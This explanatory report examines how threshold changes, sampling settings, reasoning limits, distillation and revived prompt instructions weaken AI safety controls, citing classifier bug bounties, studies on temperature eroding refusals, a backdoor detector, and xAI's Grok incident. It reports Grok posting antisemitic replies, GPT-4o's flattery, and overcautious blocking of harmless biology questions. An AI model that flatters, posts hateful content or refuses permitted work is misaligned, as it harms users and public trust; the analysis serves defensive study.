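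The effect of a threshold of 0.50 depends on how a particular classifier spreads its scores. In Berlin's test on credit-card fraud, raising the raw threshold from 0.0008 to 0.0207 reduced the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1%, but reducing it further to 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993. A step of 0.02 could therefore change the false-positive rate a lot near zero and hardly at all in the middle of the scale. A language filter will have a different scale, and so will the same filter after retraining.

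Berlin's remedy is to convert raw scores to a standard scale on which a threshold of 0.5 always flags 1 harmless item in 1,000, and 0.7 flags 1 in 10,000. After each retraining, engineers recompute the conversion from harmless traffic, and everyone who uses the scores can keep their thresholds. On transactions not used to fit the conversion, false-positive rates were within 2.3% (relative) of their targets, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. But the conversion keeps only the false-positive rate constant. Berlin points out that a detector that had lost most of its ability to catch fraud would still fit the same scale, so a team has to compare the catch rates of the old and new versions separately.

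Developers often have to move a filter's threshold. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties that paid outsiders to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. The bounties covered three generations of production classifiers, and each generation needed its own threshold.

A filter's scores can also change even if nobody retrains it. Some filters work from embeddings, lists of numbers with which another model represents a text. When that model is updated, the filter receives different numbers for the same words. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that filters of this type failed sharply once the embeddings had drifted by about 1% to 2%, and that their confidence scores became meaningless. The researchers created the drift artificially, and they think real updates would be worse. That is plausible but not certain, since a real update might leave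 the directions that a filter relies on mostly intact. They recommend tying each filter to one version of the model and retraining it with every update. The probe on Sonnet 4.5 presumably needs the same treatment, because it reads that model's internal numbers.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated prompts may flag a very different share of what real users type. Cunningham and colleagues saw a mild case of this. They set the thresholds of several systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but those systems refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. Because the error made the systems more permissive, no customer would have complained about it.

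When traffic changes, a detector's threshold can become wrong even if the detector can still tell good from bad. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. It monitors how often the model accepts words proposed by a second model, since this rate falls when a trigger is present. The normal rate differed between chat, mathematics, programming and summarising, so a threshold set on one of them could be badly wrong for another. Even on summaries, the hardest case, a triggered request looked more suspicious than a clean one about 87% of the time. The researchers recommend recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each kind of task.

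This kind of drift can easily lead a company to loosen a filter. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless medical questions and 0.1% of everything else. When medical questions make up 4% of the traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.3%. The company then signs up several hospitals, the medical share rises to 20%, and the rate climbs to almost 1.1%. Nobody has changed the filter, but it now seems broken, and the quickest fix is to raise the threshold until complaints return to normal. This loosens the filter for everyone, including users with no connection to the hospitals.

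### Some published operating points

A filter's operating point is its pair of error rates at the chosen threshold. Companies seldom publish both rates for live traffic, because they don't know how many harmful requests they receive.

The most recent refusal rate published for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is 0.05%, from the shadow test, compared with 0.38% for the version described in 2025. On a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals instead of 3,800. Most of this drop probably has causes other than the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues also tested a system of the older design with its threshold set on WildChat, and it refused only 0.073% of requests. The position of the threshold is an obvious possible cause.

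The new design seems to catch more at a similar refusal rate. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new design in about 198,000. That is about a quarter as many per attempt, although a rate based on a single discovery is unreliable.

Results like these hold only for the threshold the attackers faced. Anthropic said the classifiers it would deploy in May 2025 might be less robust than those in its public challenge, because they were smaller and it was aiming for a lower false-positive rate.

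In Anthropic's self-assessment system, Claude judges each conversation right after replying, and staff review the verdict later. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the company's figures, published in October 2026. On Claude Fable 5, the system finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate is 20 times the refusal rate of the Constitutional Classifiers, but it is acceptable because self-assessment doesn't block anyone. If a later team used the same verdicts for blocking, a million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 wrongful blocks.

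The 78% is a share of what another classifier found, so it leaves out harm that both systems miss. It also depends on the other classifier's threshold. Raising that threshold would leave only the more blatant cases, and self-assessment would probably score higher without having changed.

In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic reports what looks like an even better trade-off, with a classifier catching 94.8% of nuclear weapons questions and producing no false positives. Anthropic calls the result preliminary, and the test used synthetic conversations. A small test can also miss false positives. A filter that correctly passes 300 harmless examples could still have a false-positive rate of 1% in use.

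### When a looser filter is the better one

Wrongful blocks harm users. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's view that refusing to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but leave people without support. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

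An over-strict filter can also reduce safety if people respond by switching it off. Slack's "None" setting, for example, removes the content safety filters but keeps the other protections. In the example above, the strict threshold catches 95% of harmful requests and the loose one 85%. If customers who account for more than about a tenth of those requests get annoyed and turn the strict filter off, the loose one catches more in total.

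Claude Fable 5 launched with a biology filter that needed loosening. When a journalist typed "What is protein?" around the launch in June 2026, the system sent the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic writes that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because Fable 5 could help someone build a biological weapon and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A false positive was also less of a problem for users than a refusal would have been, since they still got an answer from a less capable Claude model.

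The August correction involved retraining the classifier, which can change how it ranks requests. Raising a threshold leaves the ranking as it was, so every harmful request that scored just above the old threshold now gets through along with the harmless ones around it. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it against harmful content. If this worked, "What is protein?" now scores well below a question about making a virus more dangerous, so the system can allow the first without allowing the second.

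Anthropic also chose to keep sending requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5. It does the same with some requests that are very likely harmless but fall within a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A team that raises a threshold to reduce complaints shrinks its safety margin without knowing how large it was, which is one reason to restrict who may raise it.

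Anthropic has published a figure for the cut in biology fallbacks, about 85%, but none for misses. It says only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure would be the same whether misses had stayed level or doubled. There may be good reasons not to tell attackers how often a bioweapon filter fails, but outsiders then have to trust Anthropic about misses, the more important half of the trade-off.

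Automation is making it faster for companies to test how well their own filters resist attack. Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all eight questions against all three generations of classifier, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks to months. A team with such a tool could attack a filter at both the old and proposed thresholds and learn within a few days roughly how much protection the filter would lose in exchange for fewer complaints.

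## Can a change of sampling settings weaken a model's refusals?

Changing the sampling settings can weaken a model's refusals, although the effect is usually modest at ordinary settings and varies a lot between models. Trained refusals are a safety control that works even when no filter is running. But the system picks the tokens of a refusal one at a time, as it does for any other text, so the decoding parameters affect refusals too. A team that raises the temperature to make stories less repetitive may also be raising it for questions about weapons.

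### A refusal as a choice between two tokens

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between scores, and lowering it widens them. The formula fails at T = 0, so at that setting software always takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

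Two other settings remove tokens before the system draws one. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only two possible first tokens. At temperature 1, the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 98% and the one that begins a compliant answer has 2%, so the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of refusing. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap between the two tokens' scores, which reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1.

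| Temperature | Chance of a complying start | Chance of at least one in four drafts | Effect of a top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 1.5% | Removes the complying token |
| 1 | 2% | 7.8% | Removes the complying token |
| 1.5 | 7% | 25% | None |
| 2 | 12.5% | 41% | None |

The middle columns assume that top-p is off. At temperature 1, the refusing token has a probability of 98%, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that token and removes the complying one. Raising top-p to 0.99 restores the complying token, because 98% is below the new threshold.

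The last column is for systems that apply the temperature before top-p, as a lot of software does. In these systems, a top-p of 0.95 also stops protecting the refusal once the temperature passes about 1.3, because the refusing token's probability then falls below 95%. An engineer who raises only the temperature can therefore undo the effect of a top-p value that someone else chose.

Showing users more drafts also raises the chance that at least one starts by complying. With four independent drafts at temperature 1, that chance is 7.8%, slightly higher than with a single draft at temperature 1.5. A designer who adds a panel of alternative answers probably doesn't think of it as a change to a safety control.

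A real answer is more complicated than this example, because a refusal can begin in many ways and the temperature also affects every later token. A model can start with "Certainly" and then decline, or apologise and then help. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) therefore judged answers to 440 unsafe requests by their content. It counted an answer that gave substantial help as compliance, even after an opening such as "I'm sorry", and counted one that began agreeably but contained nothing useful as a refusal.

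### How much the refusals weaken in tests

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received 2,650 prompts, about half of which it should have refused. The researchers recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then had it respond to every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 2, the sampled responses preserved 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, ranging from 84% to 98% across models and prompt sets.

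The next table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
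| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

At temperature 1, an ordinary setting, six of the seven models already had a lapse on more than 6% of these prompts. But some lapses are improvements, because the prompts only sound dangerous. The 91.9% figure also counts incoherent text as a lost refusal, and for one model and prompt set about 7% of the answers at temperature 2 were incoherent.

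Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changed how Qwen2.5 worded its refusals more than how often it refused. On harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding, refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5% of answers, and coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. Refusals with a familiar opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell much further, from 72.5% to 47.3% of all answers, because the model more often declined in other words. A company that counts refusals by matching stock phrases would therefore greatly overestimate the decline.

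This also limits how far the two-token example applies. In a separate analysis, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but many of those still refused in different words. Howard and colleagues found that refusals that begin as if complying were rare under greedy decoding (31 of 8,512).

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that a higher temperature made four models less consistent but didn't make them comply more. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each received 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draw) at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose label differed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1 for Llama 3.1 8B,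 and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

However, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers may have become too incoherent to help anyone, which is plausible because top-p and top-k were both off. Many changes also concerned requests whose harm is debatable. About 89% of the copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The judge also caused some of the instability by giving different labels to identical answers, which accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0.

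Higher temperatures also weakened the safety of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as safe only if all five were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1 series, the share of safe prompts fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changes to top-p and top-k had little effect.

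Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, trained reasoning models to decide, before they start reasoning, whether to refuse a request. They call the method PreSafe. Two models trained this way still refused fewer harmful requests at higher temperatures. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, failures to refuse rose markedly above a temperature of 0.8. Raising top-p and top-k also weakened the refusals, but by less.

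The two-token example helps explain why top-p matters less than temperature in practice. Raising top-p from 0.95 to 0.99 lets the model sample a complying token it would otherwise exclude only if the tokens ranked above it hold between 95% and 99% of the probability. The example falls in that range by design, but most real prompts presumably don't. Changing the temperature, by contrast, alters the probabilities for every prompt.

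### Keeping the variety and the refusals

Howard and colleagues propose a remedy called refusal-gated decoding. The system begins a greedy answer that the user doesn't see, and after each token it compares the text with a list of that model's usual refusal openings. If the text so far is "I", it could still become "I cannot", so the system continues. If the text is "Here", it matches no refusal on the list, so the system discards it and answers the original prompt at the high temperature. If the greedy answer matches a listed refusal to the end, the user receives that refusal.

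At temperature 2, the gate raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of prompts had at least one lapse in ten answers without the gate, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with it. For prompts that the models would answer anyway, the median wait grew by only 2.2% to 4.3%, because the system usually abandoned the greedy text after a few tokens. Writing a complete greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the wait. A variant uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and skips the greedy text in clear cases, which cuts the extra wait to 0.5% or less.

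A more obvious design uses a separate classifier to screen prompts and applies greedy decoding to any that look harmful. The two best classifiers in the comparison preserved about as many refusals as the gate did. But on JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, one of them triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered, so those answers lost their variety. The gate left at least 98.1% of such prompts at the high temperature.

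The gate can only restore refusals that the model gives under greedy decoding, and it also restores mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It identifies refusals by their wording, and it missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, mostly because they began by deflecting or pushing back instead of declining outright. A product team that rewrites the system prompt to ask for gentler refusals could therefore weaken the gate without knowing that it exists.

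For many products, lowering the temperature is a simpler remedy. A company could also use a high temperature only in features that need variety, such as story writing.

### Why the findings differ

The studies covered different temperature ranges. Larsen tested temperatures only up to 1, where Howard and colleagues also found modest losses in refusals. Llama 3.1 kept 99.7% of its JailbreakBench refusals at temperature 1 and 92.0% at temperature 2.

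The studies also measured safety differently. Requiring all five answers to a prompt to be safe gives a much lower figure than averaging over single answers. On a set of 60 prompts, Jiang and colleagues judged 72.7% of individual answers from Kimi k1.5, a commercial model, to be safe, but all five were safe for only 41.7% of the prompts. If every prompt had carried the same risk, all five would have been safe for about 20%. The unsafe answers were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, and generating more answers adds most of its risk on those prompts.

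A higher temperature can also produce more refusals, because it moves every two-way choice closer to an even split. In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of a complying start from 2% to 12.5%, but if that probability were 70% at temperature 1, it would fall to about 60%. A test set that mixes prompts the model usually refuses with prompts it usually answers may therefore show almost no change on average, even though many individual answers have changed.

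In the gate experiment, Llama 3.1 refused 73.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding. It refused 75.7% with the gate, which keeps the greedy refusals it recognises and samples all other responses at temperature 2. The additional refusals came from prompts that the model had answered under greedy decoding.

Without the gate, refusal rates fell for some models and rose for others. At temperature 2, Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate on the same harmful prompts fell from 88.3% to 78.7%, though some of that drop came from incoherent text. On XSTest, another set that mixes unsafe and harmless prompts, Gemma-4-E2B's refusal rate on the unsafe ones rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 93.7% of the full-size R1's responses were safe with sampling, compared with 84.7% under greedy decoding. That comparison is weaker because the greedy test used 310 prompts and the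 sampling test used only 60 of them.

A model's average refusal rate can stay the same while its safety gets worse. If a product starts to answer some requests for weapons instructions and to refuse an equal number of requests for song lyrics, the rate doesn't change, even though most people would consider the first error more serious.

### From small open models to commercial assistants

The experiments that tried a range of temperatures used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with ordinary sampling on two commercial models, Kimi k1.5 and Google's Gemini-Thinking. The share of safe responses differed by less than four percentage points on each test, though the tests with sampling again used far fewer prompts. A commercial assistant is usually larger than the open models and has had different safety training. It may also have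 filters that check the finished answer and can stop a harmful reply at any temperature. A provider that doesn't allow temperatures above 1 avoids the range with the largest losses.

Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently, but size alone doesn't seem to predict how. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model Howard and colleagues tested, lost the largest share of its refusals on WildJailbreak. But among the three Gemma models, the largest was the steadiest and the middle one the least steady.

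Raising the temperature should make compliance more likely in any model that samples its tokens this way, because the effect follows from the formula. If a model starts to comply 0.001% of the time at temperature 1, it will do so about 0.3% of the time at temperature 2. That rate is negligible in a test of a few hundred prompts but not in a service that receives thousands of harmful requests a day. The size of the effect depends on how much probability a particular model assigns to refusing, so the published percentages are poor estimates for a commercial assistant, and its developer would have to measure the effect on that assistant.

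### Less reasoning, more reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token costs money, so a company can save by limiting the reasoning or switching it off. In the R1 series, models were safer when they reasoned less.

Chen and colleagues compared smaller models from that series with reasoning on and off, using StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that violate typical usage policies. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 70.9% of the requests with reasoning on and 3.1% with it off. For the 14-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning off reduced the figure from 53.7% to 0.5%. It also made the models much worse at difficult problems. The smaller model's score on a mathematics competition dropped from 50.0% to 19.3%.

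As the reasoning limit was lowered from 1,024 tokens, failures on StrongReject fell fairly steadily. Failures on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak stayed high until the limit was below about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply. A company that halves its reasoning limit might therefore see little change in how the model handles disguised requests.

Jiang and colleagues found that R1 models were safest with no reasoning at all, but that forcing them to reason for longer than usual also made them safer than the default. They suggest that a model without reasoning relies on its safety training, while one that reasons for a long time can notice and correct an unsafe line of thought. If so, the default length gives a model enough reasoning to develop a harmful idea but not enough to reconsider it.

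The scoring in this second study probably exaggerates the difference because it judged the chain of thought together with the answer. On StrongReject, 22.4% of responses contained unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Removing the reasoning automatically removes that unsafe text, but this doesn't benefit a user who would never have seen it.

The R1 results suggest that raising reasoning effort to improve answers can be riskier than lowering it to save money. The reverse may well be true for a model that has learned to check requests against safety rules as it reasons, since less reasoning would mean less checking. PreSafe makes the setting matter less by training a model to decide before it reasons whether to refuse. After Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model this way, it refused all but 3.4% of StrongReject requests with its reasoning on, and its mathematics score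 was 46.0%.

### Smaller and compressed models

Running a smaller model also saves money. Developers often create one by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. Under greedy decoding, Jiang and colleagues judged 84.7% of the full R1's StrongReject responses safe, compared with 55.3% for the distilled version with 70 billion parameters and 19.2% for the one with 1.5 billion.

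The loss of safety depends on the test as well as the model's size. On WildJailbreak, 67.2% of the 70-billion version's responses were safe, slightly more than the full R1's 62.8%. Distillation can also weaken the safety training of the model it starts from. When a judge model compared the 70-billion version with the Llama model that DeepSeek had built it on, it rated the original safer more often. A company that swaps in a distilled model should therefore expect different refusals, even if the new model solves most of the same problems.

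Quantisation saves money without training another model. It stores each parameter with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. The rounding slightly changes the scores that go into the softmax formula. If it narrows the gap between the two tokens in the earlier example by 0.5, the complying share at temperature 1 rises to 3.3%, and if it widens the gap by 0.5, the share falls to 1.2%.

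Unlike temperature, quantisation can change which token has the highest score, because rounding can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. If a model favours refusing a borderline request by 51% to 49%, a small rounding error can make it comply even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. This follows from the arithmetic, but measuring how often it happens would require comparing the compressed model with the original on the same harmful prompts.

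Even much smaller numerical differences can change an answer. At temperature 0, Larsen got identical text from all five runs for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5, probably because the processors rounded calculations slightly differently from run to run. Most of these wording differences did not change whether the model refused. The judge's label for Qwen 2.5 changed on 9.2% of prompts, and some of those changes were the judge's mistakes.

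## What happens when a change meets old instructions or another change?

A change can do damage that testing it alone would not reveal, because the damage depends on something else in the system. That may be old code or text that a team stopped using years ago but never deleted, or another new change that a different team tested separately and found harmless.

### Sixteen hours of revived instructions

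Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly when people tag @grok in a post on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted a series of antisemitic replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name "MechaHitler".

xAI explained the incident a few days later in a statement, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, probably the software that assembles the text the model receives. The update added a set of deprecated instructions to that text, meaning instructions that xAI had withdrawn from use but not deleted. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched the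 bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. The model itself had not changed, according to xAI. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

The update revived eleven instructions. Most were ordinary, such as replying in the user's language and leaving out links. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what difference each one makes. It blamed three lines:

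- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

Two of the three lines were under the heading "Formatting". According to xAI, the lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, however hateful, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. By that account, this was a safety regression. Nobody could have judged the line about tone just by reading it, because it produces a cheerful reply to a birthday post and becomes dangerous only when Grok replies to someone hateful.

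xAI described its usual tests in the same statement. It first evaluates a new version of the model alone. It then connects that version to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's own system prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. These steps begin with a new model, and on 7 July there wasn't one. The statement doesn't explain whether xAI ran any of the tests on the code update.

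Another protection may not have covered the change for a similar reason. In May 2025, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI promised that employees could no longer modify the prompt without review, and began publishing it. But a rule about editing the prompt doesn't necessarily cover code that adds text to it, and people who read the published version presumably couldn't see the revived lines. Lawmakers asked in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which checks xAI had actually introduced after May.

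xAI deleted the revived instructions and reorganised the surrounding code. It then tested the system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the replies, and it says it added monitoring and pre-release checks. But no rollback could remove the bot's public replies, which a later model could still read. Willison (2025) quotes a later xAI post saying that the next model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

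### Doubts about xAI's account

All of this is xAI's own explanation. The company published the instructions it blamed but no figures from its ablations, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed.

Another possible cause of the Hitler posts is a change xAI made openly to Grok's published prompt around the weekend of 4 July. xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* links the posts to that instruction. In the *Times* analysis it describes, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using the system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The analysis shows that editing the prompt can shift Grok's political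 answers, but a partisan answer about government spending is much less extreme than praise for Hitler.

The timing gives xAI's version some support. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints after the public edit about answers such as one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The Nazi posts came after the second, unannounced change. But the two changes were at most a couple of days apart, and the published line may have made the revived lines more harmful, a possibility xAI's statement does not discuss.

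Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, doubted that a prompt was the main cause. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was more likely. Apparently he was speaking before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, and he was judging only the published line, which contains nothing about copying a thread's tone. His objection therefore has less force against xAI's later account. But Musk gave it some support on 12 July, when he complained in a post, which Maginative reproduces, that after hours of work on the system prompt there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

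Musk's complaint and the official statement are compatible. The model's training may explain why three lines of text were enough to cause the trouble, though the model hadn't changed and so can't explain why it began on 8 July. Messing also said he would have run a hate-speech detector on the output. On 8 July, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that no effective hate-speech filter had been checking the replies.

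The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse, because Musk has promoted Grok as a political counterweight to models like ChatGPT and because Grok 4 searched for his posts on contested issues. These are fair reasons to doubt that xAI wants a neutral chatbot, but they don't show that the company misdescribed the fault. Its account of the revived instructions is plausible, but nobody outside xAI has confirmed it.

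### A reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading loss of 1 August 2012, which followed the reuse of a feature flag, was a much better documented warning to engineers about old code. The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it could stop once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending orders without end if it ran.

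Seven years later, Knight's engineers prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange by writing code to replace Power Peg. They reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Setting the flag to "yes" now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

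The trading programme began on 1 August, and Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The staged installation had given no warning, presumably because no order carried the flag in its new sense until that day. But between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

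Knight's staff increased the losses while trying to stop them. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but incoming orders still carried the flag. The older code treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, so those servers started running it too. The rollback did not return the system to a safe earlier state because it changed only the code, not the orders. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reused a flag that once selected an unfiltered test version of its assistant, then rolled back the code while the flag was still in use.

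Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC said a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event.

The loss also depended on two mistakes made seven years apart. Moving the counter in 2005 did no harm as long as nobody used Power Peg, and missing a server in 2012 would have done far less damage if Power Peg had still stopped once an order was filled.

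### Two harmless changes

When the effect of one change depends on whether another is present, statisticians call it an interaction. A hypothetical chat assistant shows how an interaction can affect a safety instruction.

The assistant's system prompt contains a rule against giving dangerous medical advice. One team moves the rule into the first message of each conversation, because a shorter system prompt is cheaper. Another team saves memory by dropping the oldest messages from long conversations, but always keeps the system prompt. The table shows the share of dangerous requests late in a long conversation that receive a harmful answer.

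| | All messages kept | Oldest messages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Rule in the first message | 1.2% | 9.0% |

Moving the rule alone adds 0.2 percentage points and dropping old messages alone adds 0.1, so a manager who adds up the two test results would expect a rate of 1.3%. The actual rate is 9.0%, because the second change deletes the message into which the first change put the rule. The interaction is the difference between the two figures:

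9.0 − 1.2 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 7.7 percentage points

Whether the company notices depends partly on the order of its tests. If the first change is already live when the second team runs its test, that team compares failure rates of 1.2% and 9.0%, and will easily see the problem if it measures harmful answers. If the teams test at the same time, each on its own random 5% of users, only one user in 400 gets both changes. The failure rate among users with the moved rule then rises to about 1.6%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Both teams report success, and the rate rises to 9.0% when the company releases both changes to everyone.

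No company can test every combination of settings, but in this example an engineer who knew about both changes could have predicted the fault without a test. The teams needed to know that one of them relied on the first message and the other was deleting it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's account of problems with Claude Code, its programming assistant, gives real examples of changes that affect each other. The problems reduced quality for users, but neither Anthropic nor its critics reported that any safety control had failed.

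In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traces weeks of complaints to three changes.

| In effect, 2026 | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | To end long waits in which the screen seemed frozen | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
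| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | To make resumed sessions faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| 16 to 20 April | System prompt limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more | To make a wordy new model, Opus 4.7, briefer | Coding quality fell |

Only the first two of the three changes were ever live together, for about 12 days, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls all three overlapping. Anthropic added the third, the word limits, after it had reversed the other two. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation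 in feedback.

The change in reasoning effort was a simple trade-off that went wrong. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter, and Anthropic accepted that trade-off. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

The word limits came closer to an interaction. Anthropic tested them internally for several weeks and found no loss on its usual evaluations. It ran a broader set only during the investigation, while removing lines from the prompt, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company writes that the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It doesn't publish separate results for the limits and the other changes, so outsiders can't fill in the four cells of a table like the one above.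 OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, whose parts had looked beneficial individually.

### The bug that staff could not reproduce

The second change was meant to reduce repeated processing. Claude Code sends the conversation so far to the model with each request, and a cache stores the processed text so that the next request doesn't have to process it again. The cache discards this text after a long enough pause. Anthropic reasoned that the first request after an hour would have to reprocess the conversation anyway, so it could drop Claude's old reasoning at that point and send less text.

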